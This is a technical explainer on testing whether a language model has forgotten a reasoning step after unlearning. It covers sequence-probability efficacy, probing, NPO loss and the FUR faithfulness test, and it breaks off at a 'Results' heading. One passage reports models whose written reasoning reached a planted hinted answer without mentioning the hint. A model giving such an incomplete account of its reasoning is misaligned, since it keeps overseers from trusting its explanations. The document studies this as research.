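# Measuring whether a language model has forgotten a reasoning step: sequence probability, behavioural tests and probing

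## What it means for a model to forget a reasoning step

Machine unlearning methods change a trained model so that it loses chosen content and keeps the rest. They usually target personal data, copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge. Since 2025, researchers have also used them to target a single sentence of the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. It is hard to tell whether the model has forgotten such a sentence, partly because "forgotten" can mean several things, and a model can pass a test for one meaning while failing a test for another.

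A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. Activations are temporary numbers that the model computes from its parameters as it processes a particular text.

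A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, and a reasoning step is one unit of it, usually a sentence. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*. A model was given a question about the best example of an object that refracts light, with eyeglasses, mirrors, a silver bowl and television sets as the options. It wrote "Refract means to bend light," then a question about which object bends light, then a statement that eyeglasses are a great example, and finally gave the answer "eyeglasses".

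An ordinary language model will write a chain like this if the prompt calls for it, whereas a reasoning model is trained to write one, usually at length. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) defines a reasoning model as one that puts its reasoning between special marker tokens and gives the final answer after the closing marker.

To make a model unlearn something, one has to specify it with examples. The forget set contains the examples the model should lose, and the retain set contains the examples on which it should stay unchanged. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method, which adjusts the model's parameters to minimise a weighted sum of a forgetting loss on the forget set and a retaining loss on the retain set. For the refraction question, the forget set could be the sentence "Refract means to bend light" together with the question that precedes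 it, and the retain set could be reasoning steps from unrelated questions.

### Four senses of "forgotten"

If someone runs an unlearning method on that sentence and reports that the model has forgotten it, they could mean any of four things, and each needs a different kind of test.

| What "forgotten" means | Kind of test | What would count for "Refract means to bend light" |
|---|---|---|
| The exact wording has become unlikely | Likelihood of the original text | Those words, placed after the same question, get a much lower probability than before |
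| The model no longer states the content | Reading the text it generates | Neither the reasoning nor the answer conveys, in any wording, that refraction bends light |
| The model no longer uses the content to reach an answer | Checking whether the answer changes | Asked to answer without reasoning, the model picks something other than eyeglasses |
| The parameters no longer hold the content | Examining internal activations | No analysis of the activations recovers the link between refraction and bending |

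Likelihood takes little compute to measure. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains the premise behind it: the higher the probability a model gives to a token, the more firmly it has retained that token. But the measurement covers only one exact string, not its paraphrases, and when that string becomes less probable, others must become more probable. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that the probability sometimes moved to paraphrases of the unlearned text and sometimes to other concepts, depending on the order of the model's earlier training.

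The main advantage of testing generated text is that a reader can catch a paraphrase of the content the model was meant to forget. *LACUNA* (2026) defines unlearning entirely by such behaviour, requiring that the output on a forget-set prompt depart substantially from the undesirable response, even when the prompt is reworded. The weakness is that text can change while the parameters stay the same, as Maccoby and Wang's own system clearly shows. It checks a model's reasoning sentence by sentence, cuts it off at the first sentence that leaks forget-set content, and inserts a learned vector that steers the continuation towards a refusal. On a benchmark of invented authors, the forgotten facts disappeared from every answer and from nearly all of the reasoning. But the method doesn't change the parameters, so Maccoby and Wang call it mitigation and not deletion. Anyone who ran the same model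 without the add-on would get the facts back.

It is harder to tell whether a model uses a reasoning step than whether it can state it. A model could write the definition of refraction but pick "eyeglasses" for another reason, such as a strong association between lenses and light. It could also lose the definition and still reach "eyeglasses" by another route, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model still uses the definition. A changed answer is also ambiguous. When Mitsuhashi and colleagues unlearned the step that names eyeglasses, the answer to the refraction question changed, but it also changed when they unlearned an unrelated sentence about how long things take to decompose.

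Nobody can look up a sentence in a model's parameters, so researchers examine the activations those parameters produce. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes an unlearned Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters in which a simple probe (a small classifier that tries to read information from activations) suggested at the final layer that unlearning had succeeded, although the sensitive information was still recoverable a few layers earlier. A decoder trained to generate text from intermediate activations could reconstruct the content even where the simple probe had found nothing. A few steps of further training also restored the "forgotten" information. Failing to find information in the activations is therefore only weak evidence that it is gone from the parameters.

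*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) instead distinguishes three levels of forgetting: behavioural suppression, where ordinary prompts no longer bring out the content; attenuation, where the internal representations have weakened; and true forgetting, where neither outputs nor representations carry the information. It ranks these levels by how well they resist attackers, and the scheme works well for that purpose. Some researchers, though, care only about whether the model uses the information. The scheme has no separate category for this, because a defender against data extraction has little reason to care whether a fact helped the model choose between eyeglasses and mirrors.

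### Why anyone unlearns reasoning

One reason to make a model forget a reasoning step is to remove private or hazardous content that remains in the reasoning after it is gone from the answer. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, built a benchmark for the private case. They took 200 invented authors with twenty question-and-answer pairs each, added a chain of thought to every pair, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on the result. Unlearning methods that worked only on the final answers left substantial traces in the reasoning. Maccoby and Wang give an example from a model that had supposedly forgotten an author named Kalkidan Abera. Asked what had inspired Abera to write about health, the model began its reasoning by recalling an Ethiopian author of health literature, and then named one of the books. Suppressing the reasoning does not reliably solve the problem, because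 Yoon and colleagues found that forgotten answers could reappear when they forced an unlearned model to skip or shorten its reasoning.

The pattern is similar for hazardous knowledge. *GUARD* (2026) describes final answers that look safe beside reasoning that still contains the unsafe rationale. Wang and colleagues measured this problem on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that test for dangerous knowledge. They applied a standard method that pushes the model's activations on forget-set text towards random vectors. The method worked as judged by final-answer accuracy, but when a second model graded the reasoning, 19.7% of the traces still leaked something. That figure includes traces that only add some relevant background as well as more serious leaks that point to the correct option.

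If unlearned content is missing from a model's answer but appears in its reasoning, that is not necessarily proof that the parameters still hold the content. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested this inference in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*. They made a reasoning model memorise 60 invented authors, each with a distinctive phrase, and then applied unlearning to the answers only. Each test prompt supplied the first six tokens of the phrase. After unlearning, the share of answers that contained the full phrase fell from 1.00 to 0.60, while the share of reasoning traces that contained it was still 0.83.

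Li and colleagues then kept the parameters fixed and replaced the model's own reasoning with a short neutral opening. The answer rate dropped to 0.37. In a second training run, the same replacement raised it to 1.00. Because the rate changed this much while the parameters stayed fixed, it cannot by itself measure what the parameters hold. Li and colleagues add that the gap does not rule out hidden memorisation either.

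The other reason for unlearning reasoning is to test whether the model relied on it, rather than to remove secrets. For example, researchers might make a model unlearn the definition of refraction to find out whether it used that definition when it chose eyeglasses. If it would have chosen eyeglasses anyway, the written reasoning only looks like an explanation.

In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue that deleting or corrupting a sentence in the written chain removes it only from the text. The model may still retrieve the same knowledge from its parameters. Checking whether the answer changes after such an edit therefore measures what they call contextual faithfulness, which is how far the answer depends on the reasoning as written. They want to measure parametric faithfulness, which is how closely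 a written chain of thought matches what the model's parameters use to reach the answer, and this requires intervening on the parameters.

Tutek and colleagues therefore unlearn one step at a time and ask the model to answer without writing out its reasoning first. The forget set consists of the step's content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers), each paired with the text before it. They exclude function words because models that unlearned them in earlier trials often lost the ability to write out reasoning at all. The retain set consists of four steps from other questions in the same dataset. The model itself generated the steps in both sets.

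These two purposes place different requirements on a test. Someone removing private data needs the content gone from everything the model writes, and also from the parameters if attackers can access them. Someone studying faithfulness treats the change of answer as the finding, so they need separate evidence that the model has lost the step. Using the changed answer as that evidence would be circular, because the loss of the step is supposed to explain the change. Tutek and colleagues use the fall in the probability of the step's original wording, averaged over its length, so their conclusion about what the model relies on depends partly on a measurement of one exact sentence.

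### The retrained model, and why a self-written step has none

By the accepted standard, ordinary unlearning succeeds if the unlearned model behaves like a new model trained from scratch on the original data without the forget set. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) calls this retrained model the gold standard. Yu and colleagues formalise the idea as Retrain Equivalence, which requires the squared difference between the two models' predictions, averaged over a test set, to stay within a small tolerance.

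The standard is useful because it gives every test a target, which is seldom zero. Before Yoon and colleagues trained their model on the invented authors, its answers already scored 0.40 against the reference answers on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. The model could not have known anything about these people, so the overlap presumably came from echoing the questions and using stock phrases. Training raised the score to 0.74. If unlearning brings the score back down to about 0.40, the model has, on this measure, forgotten what it learned in training. Pushing the score to zero would make its answers odd without removing any more of that knowledge.

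The standard can rarely be met in practice for large models. Qiu and colleagues cite the scale of the training data and outside auditors' lack of access to proprietary datasets. Yu and colleagues identify a more fundamental problem for methods that compute their updates from the forget set alone. Developers train modern models in stages, and two models that have seen the same data in a different order can respond differently to the same unlearning procedure. For a simplified linear model, Yu and colleagues prove that the predictions of two such models diverge exponentially as unlearning continues, so they cannot both match one retrained reference. They also observed divergence in real language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. After identical unlearning, the loss of accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems varied by more than 20% depending on the order of training. The result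 does not cover methods that also use a retain set, such as Tutek and colleagues' method.

If the model wrote the step itself, there may be no document to remove before retraining. "Refract means to bend light" is an output, and it need not appear word for word anywhere in the training data. One could try to remove the knowledge behind it instead, but that knowledge is spread over dictionaries, physics textbooks, opticians' websites and many explanations of rainbows. Someone would have to decide where the definition of refraction ends and the rest of optics begins, and a model trained on the remaining data might still work out the definition from facts about lenses. The next step in the same chain, which asks what object bends light, is harder still because it asserts nothing, so it is unclear what training a model without it would mean.

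Benchmarks like R-TOFU avoid this because the model is trained on chains of thought that were written beforehand. Training again without 20 of the 200 authors in the data gives a real reference model. For a step the model wrote itself, the only available comparison is the same model before unlearning. That comparison can show how much changed, but not how much change would amount to forgetting. Tutek and colleagues do not try to bring the probability of a step to zero, since they expect that to damage the model's fluency. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, their unlearning lowered it by 44% on average. There is no way to check whether a model that had never learned the content of those steps would give them a probability 44% lower or 90% lower.

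## How the length-normalised probability of a step is calculated

A figure such as 44% comes from scoring each step twice, once with the original model and once with the model after unlearning. Tutek and colleagues call the score a length-normalised sequence probability. That name usually refers to the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens of a fixed text, but their paper uses a different equation. On long sentences, the two can give very different percentages.

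### From token probabilities to one score

The chain rule of probability turns the probabilities of single tokens into the probability of a whole sentence. The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first item, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. For a step of n tokens,

P(step | prefix) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

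where the prefix is the text before the step, and each p is the probability of one token given the prefix and all the earlier tokens of the step. In Tutek and colleagues' experiments the prefix consists of the question, the answer options and any earlier steps in the chain.

Software feeds the model the finished sentence and records the probability the model gives each token, based on the tokens before it. The model doesn't generate any text. In this method, called teacher forcing, the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written different ones. Suppose that "Refract means to bend light." splits into six tokens, and that a model gives them the following invented probabilities before and after unlearning.

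| Token | Probability before | Probability after | Natural log before | Natural log after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refract | 0.20 | 0.10 | −1.61 | −2.30 |
| means | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.69 | −0.92 |
| to | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| bend | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.51 | −3.00 |
| light | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.11 | −0.69 |
| full stop | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| All six | 0.039 (product) | 0.00072 (product) | −3.25 (sum) | −7.24 (sum) |

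The products are hard to compare with those of other sentences, because every extra token makes them smaller. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a 5-token sentence gets 0.33 and a 20-token sentence gets 0.01, although token by token they are equally predictable. To remove this effect, researchers add up the logarithms of the probabilities, divide the sum by n, and apply the exponential function to turn the average logarithm back into a probability:

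G = exp[(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n]

G is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or the nth root of their product. Adding logarithms avoids products too small for a computer to store. In the example, G falls from exp(−3.25/6) = 0.582 to exp(−7.24/6) = 0.299. Many papers instead report 1/G, which is called perplexity. Here it rises from 1.7 to 3.3, roughly as if the model had gone from fewer than two equally likely tokens at each position to more than three.

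### What teacher forcing fixes in place

Tutek and colleagues score a step after the original prefix in both the original and the unlearned model, because the unlearned model may no longer write the earlier steps of its old chain. If they scored the step after the unlearned model's new text, they could not separate a change in the step's probability from the effect of the changed text before it.

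The disadvantage of teacher forcing is that the software corrects the model at every token. After "Refract means to", an unlearned model might put most of its probability on "reflect". The software records the low probability of "bend" but inserts it anyway, which makes the next word, "light", easy to predict. Writing freely, the model would have continued from "reflect" and might never have reached the definition. The score for "light" is therefore its probability after a phrase the model would not have produced.

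A model can also predict some words in a step by copying them from the prefix. For example, the last step in the refraction chain, "Eyeglasses (A) are a great example of an object that refracts light", takes its final seven words from the question. These words can keep a fairly high probability even if the model no longer has any information about refraction.

### How the score came into unlearning research

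*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) brought this score into unlearning benchmarks and introduced the set of 200 invented authors to which R-TOFU later added chains of thought. For each question q and answer a, Maini, Feng and colleagues calculated P(a|q)^(1/|a|), where |a| is the number of tokens in the answer. Because P(a|q) is a product of |a| token probabilities, this is again their geometric mean. They describe this length correction as common practice, and earlier unlearning studies had already reported the perplexity of the answer to be forgotten.

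They also had reservations about the normalised probability, because it covers only one of the many ways to phrase an answer. They calculated it on the forget set, but judged forgetting by a separate ratio that uses a paraphrase and several wrong answers. A statistical test compares that ratio with its values in a model that never trained on the forget set.

That comparison needs a retrained model. In *OPT-OUT*, Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) used the TOFU expression to measure the unlearning of 20 real people with popular Wikipedia pages, but nobody could supply a model that had never read about them. So they dropped the statistical test and combined the normalised probability with word overlap and TOFU's ratio in one forgetting score. The probability matters even more when the model wrote the reasoning steps itself. Tutek and colleagues make two checks for damage to the rest of an unlearned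 model, and use only the fall in probability to judge whether the step itself is gone.

### Efficacy

Tutek and colleagues turn the two scores into a percentage that they call efficacy:

E = (G before − G after) / G before

For the refraction example, this gives (0.582 − 0.299) / 0.582, or 49%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses the same definition when it repeats the unlearning test.

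The formula is easier to analyse in terms of d, the average fall in log-probability per token. In the example, d is (7.24 − 3.25) / 6 = 0.665. Efficacy is then

E = 1 − exp(−d)

A fall in log-probability (d) of 0.69 per token gives an efficacy of 50%, 2.3 gives 90% and 4.6 gives 99%, so near the top of the scale, large differences in d change efficacy by only a few percentage points. Efficacy depends only on the proportional change in a step's score. A step that goes from 0.90 to 0.45 therefore has the same efficacy as one that goes from 0.02 to 0.01, although the original model was very likely to write the first and very unlikely to write the second. Efficacy also has no lower limit. If a step's score doubles, its efficacy is −100%, which cancels out a step whose score fell to zero when efficacy is averaged over many steps.

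Efficacy is also closely related to the loss used in unlearning. It is one minus the geometric mean of each token's probability after unlearning divided by its probability before. Tutek and colleagues' unlearning method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), minimises a loss that grows with the same kind of ratio, calculated for each content word of the step after the same preceding text. High efficacy therefore confirms that the training succeeded on the text it used, but is much weaker evidence about any other text.

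### The formula as printed

In the paper's own equation, the score isn't the nth root of the product. It is the product divided by n:

score = (1/n) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Dividing by n does not undo the effect of multiplying n probabilities together. With a probability of 0.8 at every token, this score is 0.066 for a 5-token sentence and 0.0006 for a 20-token sentence. In efficacy, the division makes no difference at all, because the same 1/n appears in the scores before and after unlearning and cancels out. What remains is

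E = 1 − exp(−n × d)

so the length of the step now multiplies the loss. The table shows what happens if the average log-probability falls by 0.25 per token, which means that each token keeps about 78% of its earlier probability.

| Tokens in the step | Efficacy from the geometric mean | Efficacy from the printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 71% |
| 10 | 22% | 92% |
| 20 | 22% | 99% |

For the refraction example, the printed formula gives 98% and the geometric mean gives 49%. A reader who sees 98% would probably conclude that almost nothing is left of the sentence, even though "means" still has four-fifths of its original probability and "light" still has more than half.

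It is unclear which formula produced the published percentages. Mitsuhashi and colleagues reprint the equation in the same form, but they mostly ran Tutek and colleagues' code, so their reprint does not independently confirm it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* refers to a length-normalised probability without giving its inner formula. The answer depends on what the released code does, which none of these papers explains.

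The equation may be a misprint. The text calls the score length-normalised, but the printed equation doesn't normalise for length in any useful sense. The product also starts from token 0, although the paper numbers the tokens from 1.

The results also suggest that Tutek and colleagues calculated efficacy with the geometric mean, not the printed formula. They tried a range of learning rates, which set how strongly each update changes the parameters. The highest average efficacy in these trials was 80.8%, for a model called Phi-3, at a learning rate that changed about half of its answers to unrelated questions. For a 20-token step, the geometric mean gives an efficacy of 80.8% when each token keeps 19% of its probability. The printed formula gives the same efficacy when each token keeps 92%, which seems far too mild a change for a model that badly damaged.

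This argument has a gap, because Tutek and colleagues may have averaged efficacy over passes of unlearning. They made five passes over each step and averaged specificity over them, but they describe efficacy as an average over steps and questions only. If they did average efficacy over the passes, one pass with almost no effect followed by four that wiped out the step would give about 80% under either formula. The geometric mean is still the likelier reading, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

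For a single step, both versions of efficacy rise as d rises, so they rank a weak and a strong round of unlearning in the same order. Tutek and colleagues chose the learning rate with the highest efficacy among those that left specificity at about 95% or more, and they would probably have chosen the same rate with either version. Comparisons between datasets or models are less reliable, because if the code follows the printed formula, a model that writes longer sentences will seem to forget them more thoroughly.

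### What the average hides

Even when the score is a true geometric mean, very different changes can produce the same efficacy. Suppose the probability of one key word in a 20-token step falls from 0.9 to 0.001, while the other 19 tokens stay the same. The word's log-probability falls by 6.8, which averages to 0.34 per token over the step, so efficacy is 29%. Efficacy is also 29% if the probability of all 20 tokens falls from 0.9 to 0.64.

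In practice these two models would behave differently. Tutek and colleagues generate chains with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. A token with a probability above 0.5 is always the most probable one, so a model that gives 0.64 to every token would still write the step word for word after the same prefix. Every token's probability could fall to 0.51, an efficacy of 43%, and the wording would stay the same. The model that lost the key word could not write the original step under greedy decoding. It would replace that word with another, which might be a synonym or might change the claim.

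The effect of losing one word also depends on the length of the step. The same fall in one token's probability, from 0.9 to 0.001, lowers the geometric mean by 74% in a 5-token step and by 16% in a 40-token step. The geometric mean removes the influence of length only when the loss is the same at every token. In that case the printed formula is highly sensitive to length, but it gives a 99.9% drop for the lost key word at any length.

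A reasoning step often depends on one or two words. Replacing "bend" with "absorb" in "Refract means to bend light" would make the sentence false, but the other words would look just as natural. Reporting the largest fall in probability at any single token alongside the average would show whether the loss is concentrated or spread out. This would require no extra model runs, since the software already has to calculate every token's probability.

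### Scoring content words only

The dilution is worse because Tutek and colleagues' unlearning loss targets only content words, while their efficacy equation includes every token of the step. Function words and punctuation are usually easy to predict and the loss doesn't target them, so including them mostly lowers efficacy. If half the tokens belong to content words, and each of those loses 80% of its probability while the rest don't change, efficacy over the whole step is only 55%. In the refraction example, leaving out "to" and the full stop raises efficacy from 49% to 63%.

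Scoring only the content words would match the measurement to the training, but it would leave out "not", which Tutek and colleagues don't count as a content word. In "Mirrors do not refract light", the score would cover "mirrors", "refract" and "light", the same words it would cover in the opposite claim. The score would also still include some tokens that carry little information. If a model's vocabulary splits "eyeglasses" into "eyeg" and "lasses", the second token is almost certain given the first, so it dilutes the average much as a function word does.

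A content-word score would also miss damage to the model's grammar. If the probability of "to" after "Refract means" collapses, unlearning has probably harmed the model's ability to write English, since "to" has little to do with optics. An average over all tokens includes this damage but counts it as successful forgetting. Two averages, one for content words and one for all other tokens, would distinguish a model that has lost the content of a step from one that can no longer write fluently.

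### Improbable first tokens and the length of steps

Developers sometimes choose training data by ranking worked solutions by the average log-probability a model gives them, on the theory that the model will learn best from text it already rates as likely. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, tested this ranking on 800 mathematics problems. They collected 20 solutions to each problem from four large reasoning models, scored them with a smaller model, and kept the five best-scoring solutions per problem. The ranking systematically favoured solutions with longer steps.

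They trace the effect to the first token of each step. A chain of thought can branch at the start of a new step, so any particular opening tends to be improbable. In their data, the first token of the 8-token step "But again, only some cases are covered." has a log-probability of −6.69, and the average for the step is −2.15, or a geometric mean of 0.12. A 67-token step that also begins with "But again" has a first token at −5.48 but an average of −0.41, or a geometric mean of 0.66. The first token lowers the average by 0.84 in the 8-token step and by only 0.08 in the 67-token step.

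Wang and colleagues tried two corrections. One leaves the first token of every step out of the average. The other keeps it and uses a regression to subtract the effect of the proportion of first tokens in the solution. Compared with models trained on data chosen by the leading existing method of this kind, models trained on data chosen with the first correction were about 6% more accurate on average, and those trained on data chosen with the regression were about 9% more accurate.

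Applying this to unlearning is an inference, and it holds only in part. Efficacy measures a change, so a first token that is equally improbable before and after unlearning adds nothing to that change and only increases the token count. Longer steps therefore don't automatically get a higher efficacy, although they do get a higher average log-probability in data selection. The first tokens' log-probabilities are also probably less extreme to begin with. Wang and colleagues had one model score text that other models had written, whereas Tutek and colleagues' original model scores its own greedy output, in which every token was its most probable choice. A log-probability of −6.69 is a probability of about 0.001, and a model's top choice would hardly ever be that low.

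The first token may still distort efficacy for short steps. If a chain branches at the start of a step, unlearning could change the first token's probability for reasons that have little to do with the step's content. For example, the model might become more likely to start with "To answer this" than with "Refract". If the first token's probability halves and nothing else changes, efficacy is 11% for a 6-token step and 3% for a 20-token step.

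Leaving out the first token would remove this effect, but it could also remove part of what the researchers want to measure. In "Refract means to bend light", the first token is the term the step defines. Omitting it changes the efficacy in the worked example only from 49% to 48%, because most of the loss is at "bend". Calculating efficacy with and without first tokens on real steps would show whether they matter much more than they do in this example.

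## Unlearning one step and checking whether the answer changes

Tutek and colleagues call their test FUR, short for faithfulness by unlearning reasoning steps. They make a separate altered copy of the model for each sentence in a chain of thought and compare each copy's direct answer with the original model's.

### From a written chain to an altered model

Tutek and colleagues first get two answers from the original model. For the direct answer, the prompt gives the question and the lettered options and ends with "The single, most likely answer is (", so the next token should be a letter. They rescale the probabilities of the options' letters to add up to one and take the highest. For the reasoned answer, the model first writes a chain of thought. A second prompt then gives the question, the options and the chain, and asks for a letter in the same way.

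Software splits the chain into sentences and tags the content words. Tutek and colleagues skip any sentence with fewer than two content words, which is usually a stray list number such as "1." The refraction sentence would give four training examples: "Refract", "means", "bend" and "light". The researchers make five passes over the examples, with one parameter update per pass, and then go back to the original model before starting on the next sentence, so no copy unlearns more than one sentence.

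Tutek and colleagues also restrict which parameters can change. Each layer of these models has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. They update only the second feed-forward matrix, which produces the block's output, because earlier research found that this part of the network works like a memory for facts. Anything the model stores elsewhere could survive the unlearning. They also tried ROME and MEMIT, two methods for editing individual facts, but these need each fact in a fixed format and worked poorly with paraphrases. The exact form of the update seems to matter less. In a small trial with 30 questions per dataset, they froze the matrix and trained small add-on matrices instead (a technique called LoRA), and about as many answers changed.

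### The loss: negative preference optimisation with a KL term

The obvious way to unlearn a text is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse, adjusting the parameters to make the text less probable. Log-probability has no lower limit, so gradient ascent can keep reducing it indefinitely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent on TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, soon destroyed the model's general abilities and left it writing gibberish. They designed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to slow this collapse.

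NPO adapts a method for training models on human preferences, in which each example pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. Zhang and colleagues keep only the rejected response, which is the text to unlearn. Tutek and colleagues apply it to single content words and add a second term to protect the rest of the model:

loss = (2/β) × average of ln[1 + (q / q₀)^β] + KL

Here q is the probability that the model in training gives a content word after its original prefix, q₀ is the probability that the frozen original model gives the same word, and β is a constant. At the start of training q equals q₀, so the ratio is 1. As q falls towards zero, so does the logarithm, but unlike the gradient ascent loss, it cannot go below zero.

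The ratio also controls how hard each word is pushed down. Writing r for q/q₀, the update for a word is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

which equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the word loses probability. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the parameters drift away from their starting point in proportion to the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO. They also prove that NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

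Tutek and colleagues set β to 0.1, which makes this brake weak. A word that has lost half its probability still gets 97% of the full push, and a word that has lost 99% gets 77%. Over the range of changes in their experiments, NPO should therefore behave much like gradient ascent. The model probably stays intact because of the small number of updates, the learning rate and the KL term.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. Here it compares the whole next-token distributions of the altered and original models at the content words of the four retain-set sentences. The two terms have equal weight. The retain sentences come from other questions, so they protect the model's general ability to write such sentences better than they protect its other knowledge about light.

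Efficacy is calculated on the same words and prefixes as this loss, so a high value partly reflects how well the optimiser reduced the loss. Zhang and colleagues had a more independent check in their own experiments, because on TOFU they could compare the unlearned model with one that had never been trained on the forgotten authors.

### Controls and the choice of learning rate

A large enough learning rate will lower any sentence's probability, but it will also damage much else in the model. To detect this damage, Tutek and colleagues set aside 20 questions from the same dataset and measure the share of the model's answers that stay the same after unlearning, which they call specificity. Each changed answer lowers specificity by five percentage points. They also test general ability on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Testing every altered copy would take too much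 compute, so they test only the copies made by unlearning steps from ten randomly chosen chains, about 50 in total.

For each model and dataset, they tried several learning rates on 30 questions and chose the one with the highest efficacy among those that left specificity at about 95% or more. In making this choice, they rightly ignored how often the target answers changed, since selecting for that would have inflated the result.

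The specificity condition limits how much a step can be unlearned. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on OpenBookQA, the chosen rate gave 37% efficacy and 97% specificity in these trials. The next rate up gave 68% efficacy, but specificity fell to 88%. Phi-3 lost specificity more easily on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the highest rate that met the condition lowered the steps' probability by only 9%.

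Tutek and colleagues would not want efficacy to reach 1, because the model should still be able to write the original step. Zhang and colleagues' results support some restraint in unlearning. On TOFU, models unlearned with NPO moved a moderate distance from the original model on the forget set and then levelled off. With a retain term added, they wrote fluent sentences that contained wrong facts. But neither paper gives a level of efficacy at which a reasoning step counts as forgotten, so the choice of learning rate depends on how much damage the model can take.

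The specificity figure is also an average over the five passes, but the final answer comes from the copy altered by all five. Suppose that, of 20 unrelated answers, none differ from the original after the first two passes, one differs after the third, and two differ after the fourth and fifth. Average specificity is then 95%, but the final copy's specificity is 90%.

### FF-HARD and FF-SOFT

FF-HARD counts a chain as faithful if at least one of the altered copies gives a different direct answer from the original model. The published figure is the percentage of questions whose chains meet this condition. Tutek and colleagues justify the "at least one" rule by arguing that a single step the model relies on is enough to show that the chain captures the gist of the model's internal reasoning.

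FF-SOFT scores each step by subtracting the probability of the original answer after unlearning from its probability before. If the model gave "eyeglasses" a probability of 0.90 and a copy that has unlearned the definition of refraction gives it 0.55, the definition scores 0.35. FF-HARD would not count this step because the answer has not changed, but it would count a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 that made another option the most probable. Tutek and colleagues define FF-SOFT as running from 0 to 1, but it can be negative, because unlearning some steps raises the probability of the original answer.

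Longer chains have more chances to pass FF-HARD, but specificity only describes the damage from unlearning one step. Suppose each altered copy changes 5% of unrelated answers at random. The chance that at least one copy changes a given unrelated answer is then 19% for a chain of four steps and 34% (1 − 0.95⁸) for a chain of eight. General damage alone could therefore produce an FF-HARD of 34%, even when specificity is high. In practice, the same few questions the model is unsure about probably change each time, which would make the figure lower.

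A fairer comparison uses the share of single steps that change the answer when unlearned. Tutek and colleagues found rates between 8% and 32% on four of the datasets. Even the lowest rate is higher than the roughly 5% of unrelated answers that changed in the worst case, so general damage probably doesn't explain most of the changes. But the comparison slightly favours the method, because specificity includes the early, milder passes.

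The changes also cluster in certain questions. For the larger Llama model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, unlearning changed the answer for 20% of steps, and chains averaged 4.4 steps. FF-HARD was 40%, but it would have been about 62% if the changes were spread evenly. The answers to some questions must therefore change after several different steps are unlearned, either because those steps carry the same information or because the model was close to switching anyway.

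Later researchers have added a graded version of the measure, which is the proportion of a chain's steps whose unlearning changes the answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses it alongside FF-HARD. With this version, long chains no longer have an automatic advantage, but a chain with one essential step and seven padding sentences scores only 0.125. Sun and colleagues also use faithfulness scores to choose which of several chains to train a model to imitate, so a flaw in the measure could affect the model's training.

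### Why the direct and reasoned answers must match

Tutek and colleagues use direct answers because an altered copy of the model will usually write a different chain of thought, and the new text could itself change the answer.

This creates another problem, because the chain they are testing came from a model that did reason first. They have to assume that the same reasoning also produces the direct answer. They therefore keep only the questions on which the original model's direct and reasoned answers agree. They argue that one can confidently say the model reasons the same way both times only for these questions.

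Agreement is weak evidence for that. StrategyQA's questions require several facts, but their answers are yes or no, so two unrelated processes would often agree by chance. The filter also removes the questions on which writing out the reasoning changed the answer, which are the ones where the chain most clearly had an effect. It keeps only questions the model answers the same way without a chain. There are many of these, as the chains added little accuracy on some datasets. The larger Llama model answered 82% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly without written reasoning and 84% with it.

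Some other tests would classify all the remaining chains as after-the-fact justification, because removing the chain leaves the answer unchanged. Tutek and colleagues reasonably reply that a chain written after the model has settled on an answer can still be a true account of how it got there. FUR tests whether a chain describes knowledge the model also uses when it answers without a chain, so it reveals little about problems the model can solve only by writing out its reasoning.

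The filter can discard a lot of data. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applies FUR to questions with a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. It tests chains that ended at the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the easier ARC questions, only 83 of 158 of these chains met the matching condition.

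### Results

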